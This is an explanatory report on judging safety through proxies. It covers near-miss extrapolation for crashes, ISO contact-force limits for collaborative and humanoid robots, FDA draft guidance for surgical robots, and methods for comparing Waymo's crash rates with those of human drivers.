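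A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate can look good partly because patients have dropped out. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among those still available for a heart recording in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe rhythm disturbances, against 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic and said they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. A count of near misses has the same weakness if it leaves out encounters that ended in a crash.

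*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result to patients with heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any on record, such as a once-in-a-century flood. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crashes from near misses alone, treating a crash as a near miss whose TTC reached zero.

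The analyst records the lowest TTC in each encounter, keeps the encounters below a threshold of c seconds and fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below c they fell. The curve gives the chance R that a near miss goes all the way to zero:

R = (1 + ξc/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the values and ξ the shape of the curve's tail. Multiplying R by the number of near misses gives the expected number of crashes.

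For example, suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, 100 below 1 second and 10 below half a second. The number falls to a tenth with each half-second, so continuing the pattern, which corresponds to ξ = 0, gives one crash a year. If σ stays the same, the formula gives almost nine crashes a year when ξ is 0.15 and none when ξ is −0.15. The near misses alone may not be enough to tell these values of ξ apart.

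The method also assumes that encounters are independent, that conditions stay stable and that crashes arise in the same way as near misses. The last assumption failed in the 100-car study, in which researchers fitted 100 American cars with cameras and radar for about a year. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud) used the study's near misses to predict how many times the cars would run into the vehicle in front. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number was 0.07 to 0.09, but the actual number was 14.

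Only 29 of the 384 relevant near misses had radar data good enough for the calculation, and all of those happened at higher speeds. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic, so the researchers were using a curve that described one kind of event to predict another. The narrow confidence interval did not reflect this mismatch, because it allowed only for random variation within the model.

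Other tests came out better, though some of them were weak. Jonasson and colleagues describe one on a stretch of Michigan road, where the method predicted 12 departures from the road a year and there were 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. Many departures do no damage, so the prediction could be right, but many other predictions would also fit the crash figure. In a study of right-angle collisions at junctions around Lafayette, Indiana, the chart of results has a scale that ends at 50 and leaves out one junction for which the method had predicted 387 crashes.

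*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method on simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds. With a driver model trained on real traffic, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the actual crash rates. When the researchers pooled the near misses from repeated simulations before fitting the curve, only three did. With a conventional rule-based driver model, none did. Counting the learned model's simulated crashes directly didn't work either, giving 47,304 crashes a year at one junction where the actual rate was 2.67.

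The five successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because three years of records contain few crashes and the intervals are therefore wide. At a junction with one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been right all five times. In addition, the printed formula for annual crashes multiplies R by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of near misses in each period. If the researchers calculated it that way, their predictions matched the crash records partly by luck.

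Researchers have reasonable grounds for using near misses as a research tool. According to McClafferty and Walker, Guo and colleagues concluded in 2010 that crashes and near misses appear to have similar causes and strongly related frequencies. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a study of 2,000 near misses from a larger American project, found them useful for modelling events of moderate and high severity. It left the most extreme crashes, which matter most for a claim about deaths, to future research.

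### Tests for a surrogate

Before a safety claim relies on a surrogate, its developer should be able to show six things:

1. **The surrogate events and the crashes happen in similar circumstances.** A comparison of speeds would have exposed the problem in the 100-car data before anyone fitted a curve.
2. **Past changes in the surrogate went with changes in harm.** Software versions with fewer near misses should also have had fewer crashes. A correlation between roads can't replace this evidence.
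3. **Systems with the same surrogate value have similar crash rates.** This is Prentice's condition, and crash counts will usually allow only a rough check.
4. **Engineers have looked for harm that the surrogate would miss.** They should answer VanderWeele's questions in writing and report results separately for each type of road and road user.
5. **The conclusion does not depend on the threshold.** The developer should choose the threshold before seeing the results, then repeat the analysis with stricter and looser ones.
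6. **Predictions beat a simple guess.** The developer should record them before counting the crashes and compare them with a single figure applied everywhere.

A new company can't pass the second and third tests, because both require crashes. It can still make a narrower claim, for example that the latest version of its car gets into fewer conflicts than the previous one. It should identify those conflicts from the positions and speeds of everyone involved, include the ones that ended in a crash, and report how often the car responded too late. Systems A and B would then have 1,000 conflicts each, and B's 20 late responses would count against it.

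## Setting pass marks for robots that touch people

A robotaxi company that relies on near misses has to show for itself that they predict crashes, but a factory that installs a robot arm next to its workers can take its proxy from an international standard. The proxy is the force and pressure with which the arm hits or squeezes someone. The standard also sets the *pass mark*, the value at which the robot counts as safe enough. Using the standard saves work, but its pass mark comes from experiments on particular people with particular kinds of contact, so it may not suit other people or robots.

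### Contact limits

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works near people without a fence. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes four ways to make this safe. One, *power and force limiting*, lets the robot touch people while moving, as long as the contact stays below set limits. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, lists force sensors, touch-sensitive covers and speed caps among the ways to stay below those limits.

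The limits cover 29 places on the body and distinguish clamping from brief impact. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots explains that clamping traps and squeezes a body part, such as a hand. An impact is "more like a bump or knock", and people can take much more force that way. For most of the body, the impact limit is twice the clamping limit. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF points out that the robot may not hit anyone's head at all.

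The integrator, the company that fits the robot into a workplace, lists the ways the robot could touch someone, such as pinning a hand to a table or bumping a chest. For each contact, the integrator drives the robot at working speed into a measuring device made of a force sensor behind a spring that compresses roughly as that part of the body would. A 2018 test method from the American trade association RIA specifies the device's stiffness and damping for each body region. The contact passes if the force and the pressure both stay below their limits.

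ISO/TS 15066 contained limits and calculation methods but no specific guidance on testing, according to the Belgian research centre Sirris. The Robot Report says ISO moved its requirements for collaborative robots into ISO 10218, the revised standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Inmotion, a vendor, writes that the limits stayed the same but testing became mandatory for integrators who claim to use power and force limiting.

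### From a force limit to a speed limit

Engineers can estimate a robot's maximum permitted speed before testing it. The calculation in ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a mass with a spring in front of it and the robot as a second mass that runs into the spring. Each has an *effective mass*, the mass that takes part in the collision. A robot arm's effective mass is less than its total mass because the base stays still.

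If both masses can move freely, only some of the robot's kinetic energy goes into squeezing the body. That part is ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and

μ = 1 / (1/m_body + 1/m_robot).

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). At the moment of greatest compression the two energies are equal:

½μv² = F²/(2k), so v = F / √(μk).

Setting F to the impact limit gives the highest permitted speed. The table shows this speed for a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg, using the 2016 specification's values for the hand and the chest.

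| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Stiffness, k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Combined mass, μ | 0.57 kg | 9.2 kg |
| Impact limit | 280 N | 280 N |
| Highest permitted speed | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Peak force at 1 m/s | 207 N | 480 N |

At 1 m/s, the robot passes if it can hit only a person's hand, but fails if it can hit their chest. The chest is softer, but it is so heavy that it hardly moves when hit, while a free hand is knocked aside.

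The verdict also changes if the hand is resting on a table. The hand can't move away, so its effective mass is in practice infinite and μ rises to the robot's full 12 kg. This lowers the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.30 m/s. If the robot keeps pushing, the lower clamping limit of 140 N also applies.

A sharp tool changes it more. DGUV (2019) describes the permitted force as a curve that depends on the area of contact, A:

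permitted force = the smaller of p × A and F,

where p is the pressure limit and F the force limit. Take an illustrative pressure limit of 400 N/cm² for impacts to the hand. A blunt part with a contact area of 1 cm² may press with the full 280 N. A screwdriver tip with an area of 0.1 cm² may press with only 40 N, which reduces the permitted speed to about 0.19 m/s. Nelson Shea asked an industry conference whether a robot that is itself harmless would be acceptable if it were handling a knife. If the edge touches a thousandth of a square centimetre of skin, the same formula permits 0.4 N, and no useful speed is slow enough.

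A test result therefore applies only to one combination of arm, tool, task and layout, even if the maker sells the arm as "collaborative". Inmotion lists changes to any of these, or to the program, as typical reasons for an immediate reassessment.

### What the limits rest on

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on 100 volunteers to find the pressure at which pain began. The probe was semi-sharp and the pressure built up slowly, so the study tested only one kind of clamping. The force limits for blunt contact come from older literature, and ISO's committee multiplied the clamping limits by a scaling factor to get the impact limits. Fraunhofer IFF distinguishes values verified by volunteer studies from unverified ones from the literature. The 280 N in the worked example is a literature value multiplied by two, and the Mainz study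 did not test it.

There are good reasons to use pain as a proxy for injury. Researchers can't injure volunteers to find out how much force it takes, and pain usually begins well before tissue is damaged, so the proxy errs on the side of caution. But a pain threshold doesn't show how likely an injury is above it. If a robot exerts 300 N against a limit of 280 N, the integrator knows that it fails, but not whether it would bruise someone or break a bone. Some people, such as those with nerve damage, also feel pain late or not at all. And a harmless bump could make a worker jump back into another machine.

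Pain thresholds vary from person to person, so the committee also had to decide whose to use. If it set a limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded thresholds, for example, three-quarters of the volunteers would have felt pain before the pressure reached it. A hundred people are also too few to rule out uncommon injuries. Even if all 100 had been pressed to the limit without harm, the injury rate among similar people could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule. Meeting a force limit, like meeting the A_RMS limit for oximeters, provides little evidence about people who differ from the test group.

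Better data on impacts exist. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021) struck more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and squeezed them with an algometer, a pressing instrument. From the results it calculated limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places, so it did not need to estimate impact limits by scaling up clamping limits. If Inmotion is right that the 2025 revision did not change the limits, the standard still uses the older figures. Agreement on limits for machinery in general has been difficult too. A draft report on them, covering contact with the body up to the shoulders, has been referred back to its committee (ISO, 2025).

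The measuring device adds a further approximation. IFA, a research institute of the German accident insurers, warns that the springs in these devices sometimes differ in stiffness from the body region they represent, so users have to convert the reading. In the spring model, force is proportional to the square root of stiffness. A reading of 200 N on a 25 N/mm spring therefore corresponds to 200 × √(75/25), or about 346 N, on a hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. This correction would change the result from a pass to a fail.

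The limits are still useful because they give integrators a common test that many dangerous installations clearly fail. A factory arm bolted to a bench is also close to the situation the committee had in mind. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly calls ISO/TS 15066 a baseline that needs careful interpretation because its assumptions can affect a safety assessment.

### Robots that can fall

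Those assumptions don't fit humanoid robots as well. Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid, 1.7 metres tall, topples like a rigid pole. Its top has an effective mass of 20 kg and moves at about 2.6 m/s after tipping through 30°. If it hits someone's chest at that speed, the spring formula gives a force of about 1,500 N, more than five times the impact limit. Capping the motors' force doesn't prevent this, because gravity supplies the energy.

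An arm's effective mass also depends on how far it is stretched out and what the rest of the body is doing. For example, it increases when a humanoid leans into a movement. The integrator of a fixed arm can check a short list of postures, but a walking robot can come into contact with people from any side, at any height, while carrying something.

Testers have more contacts to check when a robot's software has learned its movements from data. A conventionally programmed arm repeats the same path, so testers can measure each contact along it. A learned controller may reach for the same cup differently each time, and retraining can change all of its movements. Testers can therefore only sample the possible contacts, though simulation lets them sample more. Engineers could put a separate speed limiter between the learned controller and the motors. This would make the worst contact predictable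 for a fixed arm, but on a balancing robot it might block a quick step needed to stay upright.

The people may differ too. In a home, an arm swinging at adult waist height could hit a small child's head, and ISO/TS 15066 permits no impact to the head. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather's presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, lists untrained users and dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards overlook.

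ISO is writing a standard for robots that must balance actively. According to its proposal, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots (ISO). Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. By June 2026 the first part, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft open for consultation. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO plans a second part on integrating the robots into such workplaces.

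Household robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, whose revision was in the final approval phase in June 2026. The revision covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different situations of use, but it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee calls these omissions a problem. A manufacturer of a home humanoid will have to choose its own pass mark and defend it, or adopt one set for factory robots and explain why it fits.

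### The Figure AI lawsuit

A dispute over impact tests reached a US court before any of these standards was finished. On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful dismissal. Figure had fired him in September, days after he made what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

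Gruendel says he ran impact tests on the company's Figure 02 robot. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", as Futurism reports. He also estimated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint alleges that a robot dented a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that Figure had no formal system for tracking near misses, according to a summary by the law firm DDG.

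Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling on the allegations, so the test results remain one side's account.

Even if Gruendel's measurements are accurate, their implications depend on details of the contact. The pain threshold differs between body regions, and the force on a skull depends on the contact area and on the spring in the measuring device. If both of his comparisons describe the same blow to the same part of the body, they imply that a skull fractures at less than ten times the pain threshold. A robot that stays below the pain limit would then have a useful safety margin, but this robot would not.

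The result also doesn't show how likely such a blow is. Most industrial robots are strong enough to break bones, but a robot that works behind a fence can still be safe. The contact limits matter once people can come within reach. ISO/TS 15066 gives no permissible force for a blow to the head, so a developer would have to base a safety claim on preventing the blow.

### Surgical robots

A surgical robot has to press on and cut tissue, so staying below the pain threshold can't be its pass mark. In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) says this appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on the subject, although surgeons in the United States have used such robots since 1992.

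*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Susan Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft that covers the system's stability, its latency (the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's), how well it controls the instruments' motion and position, and its image quality. The draft also covers clinical data, training and labelling. It applies to robots that a practitioner controls or supervises directly. It excludes autonomous systems and those operated from outside the operating room, and the FDA scheduled a workshop on them for 2 and 3 December.

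Latency and position error are plausible proxies for harm, since a surgeon working with a delayed instrument may cut too far. But a latency limit of, say, 100 milliseconds needs evidence that patients do worse above it. The draft calls for clinical data alongside the engineering measures, but neither Kelly nor Medmarc describes a requirement to connect the two. A year earlier, SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, complained that regulators often relied on technical benchmarks that "may not translate to meaningful clinical outcomes".

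In March 2026 the FDA cleared instruments for the da Vinci surgical robot that measure force at the tip and let the surgeon feel it. The manufacturer submitted bench tests, including checks of jaw force and the sensors, but no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments*. The instruments update an earlier version, so bench tests may be enough to show that the new ones work as well as the old, but not that patients recover better when the surgeon can feel the force.

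Manufacturers want more freedom in how they make their case to the FDA. Their trade association, AdvaMed, urged the agency in a letter of 23 November to make the guidance "more risk based and less prescriptive" (Targeted News Service). Other comments raised questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

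When outcome data are missing, the FDA can instead limit what a manufacturer claims about a device. For example, the label of MIRA, a small surgical robot, must state that its safety and effectiveness have not been evaluated for cancer treatment or prevention outcomes, including survival and recurrence (Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*). The manufacturer can have this statement changed or removed by submitting clinical data that satisfy the agency.

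## Comparing crash rates fairly

Makers of surgical robots and humanoids often have no outcome data, but Waymo has driven enough miles for analysts to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. A crash count is still a proxy for danger, and it depends on which collisions are reported. A crash rate also depends on whose miles the analyst divides by and which human drivers Waymo is compared with. In federal data for 2021 to 2024, Waymo's crash rate can range from 88% below the human rate to 83% above it, depending on which collisions the analyst counts.

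### Which collisions count

American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

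Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has held robotaxi operators to a stricter rule for reporting crashes. Until June 2025, any physical contact counted as a crash. One report describes a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, so they don't match police records.

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the two crash rates comparable. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, and two more whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, leaving 736.

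The researchers then read the company's account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the vehicle's expensive sensors and the company's fame. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted the 80 incidents rated "yes" and the 79 rated "maybe", but not the 577 rated "no".

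Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, and 64 of those 372 counted (25 "yes" and 39 "maybe"). Waymo published a driverless mileage of 49.957 million for the period, so its rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

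| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin row, because two crashes in so few miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. The total could also be misleading, because Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, while the human miles come mostly from Phoenix and Los Angeles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a human rate of about 3.84 and a difference of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly affects the comparison.

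An involvement is one vehicle in one crash. A collision between two human drivers therefore counts as two involvements, and the human mileage total includes both cars' miles. Counting each collision once on the human side would be a mistake, because it could almost halve the human rate without changing Waymo's.

### Changing the counting rule

The table below applies four rules to the same 372 driverless Waymo incidents and compares each result with the human rate of 4.06.

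| Incidents that count | Number | Per million miles | Against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police involved (estimate) | 83 | 1.7 | 59% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

Whether Waymo looks safer or more dangerous than human drivers depends on the reporting rule used to count incidents. The two crash rates would be equal if 203 of the 372 incidents (55%) counted, but the IIHS researchers counted 17%.

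The narrower rules are fairer because the human figure includes only crashes reported to the police. The last row compares that figure to every known contact with a robotaxi, and many of these contacts were so slight that few people would call the police about them. In 429 of the 736 incidents the automated car was standing still, and Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

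An analyst can also correct the mismatch by adding unreported crashes to the human rate. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Dividing the reported human rates by the shares that are reported, 40% and 68%, raises the total from 4.06 to about 8.6 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate of 7.4 13% lower than the human rate. Elsewhere on its site, Waymo puts the unreported share of property-damage crashes at 69.7%, which would raise the human total to about 10.6 and make Waymo's rate 30% lower. Both results assume that unreported human crashes resemble the minor contacts that robotaxi companies report, and Teoh and colleagues point out that this is only an assumption.

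Their own method relies on judgement instead. Most of the 64 crashes are "maybe" cases, and the companies' narratives are often vague or partly redacted. The researchers checked their classifications against the federal record, which showed police involvement in 16% of the "no" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" and 68% of the "yes". They concluded that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. But the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 incidents. In all, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 incidents, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents gives the 83 in the table. This suggests that 68% is not a conservative estimate, although 83 is not a more accurate count, since officers may attend a minor collision because a robotaxi is blocking the road.

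In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) repeated the exercise with a language model and a written set of rules. The model classed 26.8% of a comparable set of incidents as "yes" or "maybe", compared with 21.6% for the IIHS. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million, still 61% below the human rate.

The model introduced its own errors. Its answer changed in about 18% of cases when Jang added or changed details that were irrelevant under the rules. It also rejected 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the company's narrative didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that mistake by using the separate airbag field in the federal data.

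A simpler rule, such as counting every crash in which a vehicle was towed, would remove the judgement but introduce a bias. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Robotaxi companies tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, sometimes after only a knock to a sensor. When the severity test included any tow, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes qualified.

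### Miles, roads, vehicles and dates

Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS's criteria before it withdrew its cars over an incident in which one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Without Cruise's full mileage, nobody can tell whether 41 crashes is high for the distance its cars drove.

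Human mileage figures are also imperfect because they are government estimates. In Phoenix, the estimate fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes barely changed. This raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55 and made Waymo look better by comparison. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting, but say their conclusions held up in basic checks.

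The comparison excludes interstates and freeways for both groups, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years. The result therefore applies to ordinary streets. Waymo said in August 2026 that it would soon begin driverless testing on freeways in Dallas, and a safety claim about those roads will need its own comparison.

The Waymo and human miles differ even on ordinary streets. Nearly half of Waymo's counted crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco itself, while the IIHS's human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own benchmark uses county data, gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. The next table compares the human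 injury-crash rates per million miles from the IIHS and from Waymo's benchmark. The middle column removes the allowance by multiplying Waymo's published figure by 0.68.

| | IIHS | Waymo, without the allowance | Waymo, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.38 | 2.03 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.28 | 3.35 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.93 | 7.25 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the first two columns nearly agree. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is almost four times the IIHS's. Waymo's injury-crash rate there, 0.70 per million miles, is 90% below its own benchmark but only 45% below the IIHS's. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, since dense city streets tend to have more crashes per mile than suburbs. But it relies on a model of how crash risk varies between neighbourhoods, and that model heavily affects the estimated benefit in San Francisco.

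The choice of which vehicles to count matters less. The IIHS included every kind of human-driven vehicle, while Waymo's benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, but these account for more than 90% of urban miles. The choice would matter more in a comparison of deaths, because motorcyclists die much more often per mile.

Dates matter because reporting rules change. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), since June 2025 an operator has had to report a minor collision only if at least one of three conditions is met: the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or its own car did the hitting. A raw count of federal reports would fall after that date even if the cars drove as before. The change may also affect injury counts slightly. Waymo says the order covers every crash with an injury, but by NHTSA's description, an operator could omit a crash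 in which another driver bumps the robotaxi, someone has a minor injury that doesn't need hospital treatment, and the damage is small.

### Which human driver

The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace typical driving, but it is too lenient for a claim that a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues note that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe".

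Stricter benchmarks are harder to build because few sources record both the crashes and the mileage of a particular group. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. Its rates for human and automated driving range from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for all human drivers in the region is 2.4, presumably because the paper's sources include many more minor collisions. A benchmark from one study therefore can't be compared with a robotaxi rate from another.

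### Injuries, airbags and insurance claims

Analysts can avoid some of these judgements by counting outcomes that are easier to recognise in both sets of records. The following Waymo figures cover 220.6 million driverless miles up to March 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
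| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Airbag deployments are a useful measure because they leave a clear record and don't depend on anyone complaining of pain. Waymo does not adjust the airbag and serious-injury rows for unreported crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. The serious-injury row contains about 3 crashes against an expected 50. That count is small, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 8.8 crashes, would be 82% below the benchmark.

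In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and at least 841 people spared injury. The last figure is an estimate of the injury crashes avoided, assuming at least one injured person in each. Combined with the 82% reduction, it implies about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones. Without the allowance for unreported human injuries, the expected number would be about 700, the reduction about 73% and the number of crashes avoided about 510. The allowance therefore accounts for more than a third of the 841, but Waymo's rate is well below the human one with or without it.

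Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. They split the crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang describes. Later figures show the same pattern. By March 2026, Waymo had 13 injury crashes of that type, against 340 expected. Rear-end collisions fell much less, with 73 against 139 expected. Among the IIHS's two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit the other vehicle twice.

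Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi would not normally have a successful claim against Waymo. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims from human drivers. The results, reproduced by Insurance-Canada.ca (2025), show nine property-damage claims, 88% fewer than expected, and two bodily-injury claims, 92% fewer. Those percentages imply expected totals of about 75 and 25. Claims can arrive long after a crash, so the counts may rise, but claims provide a check that doesn't depend on how the police record crashes.

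These metrics measure different things but share some weaknesses. Waymo took part in the insurance study and supplied the mileage for all of them, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

### Empty cars, rare deaths and the company's own mileage

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries or had unknown outcomes as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Increasing Waymo's injury-crash rate in the same proportion raises it from 0.28 to 0.39 per million miles, which is 74% below the human rate instead of 81%.

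That correction is needed for claims about how well the car drives, but not for claims about how many people get hurt on the roads, since an empty seat does prevent an injury. Claims about injuries should, however, count any extra traffic that empty robotaxis create. Jang's data show that the correction can be larger for severity. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars overall and 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. This comparison is still imperfect because trips with passengers may also differ in route and time of day.

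Deaths were too rare for the IIHS to compare. Human drivers in its data had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 in 50 million miles and have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's zero is weak evidence. Over 270 million miles, the fleet would average about six, so comparing fatal crashes is more informative now than it was in 2024. This rate doesn't replace the earlier 275-million-mile calculation for deaths, because it counts crashes and covers only city streets. Waymo's September summary combines deaths with serious injuries.

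The objection that Waymo supplies its own mileage is easier to test. The IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 16 million driverless miles in the period while claiming 50 million. An error that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could change the percentages. Outsiders could check the mileage only if companies were required to report it.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was a quarter to a half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, robotaxis rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal. These results include Cruise and other companies that don't publish mileage. They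 can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall, and if robotaxis provoke rear-end collisions by braking abruptly, the rear-end ratio makes them look safer than they are.

### Tesla's missing miles

In January 2017 NHTSA reported that crash rates in Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. The agency had counted airbag deployments, which fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, but its mileage data were incomplete.

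That calculation needs each car's mileage at installation, which Tesla had not supplied for many cars. In an invented example, 100 cars each drive 20,000 miles before installation and have two airbag deployments between them, so the true rate is one per million miles. If the last recorded mileage for each car is 10,000, an analyst who uses that figure counts only half the distance and gets two per million. If the true rate after installation is still one per million, it will look like a 50% improvement.

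The research firm Quality Control Systems obtained the data and published a reanalysis in 2019. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records, and among those the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. This removes the support for the 40% figure, but it doesn't show that Autosteer caused crashes, since the cars with complete records may have been unusual. NHTSA had also compared cars before and after they received the software, without checking whether drivers had it switched on.

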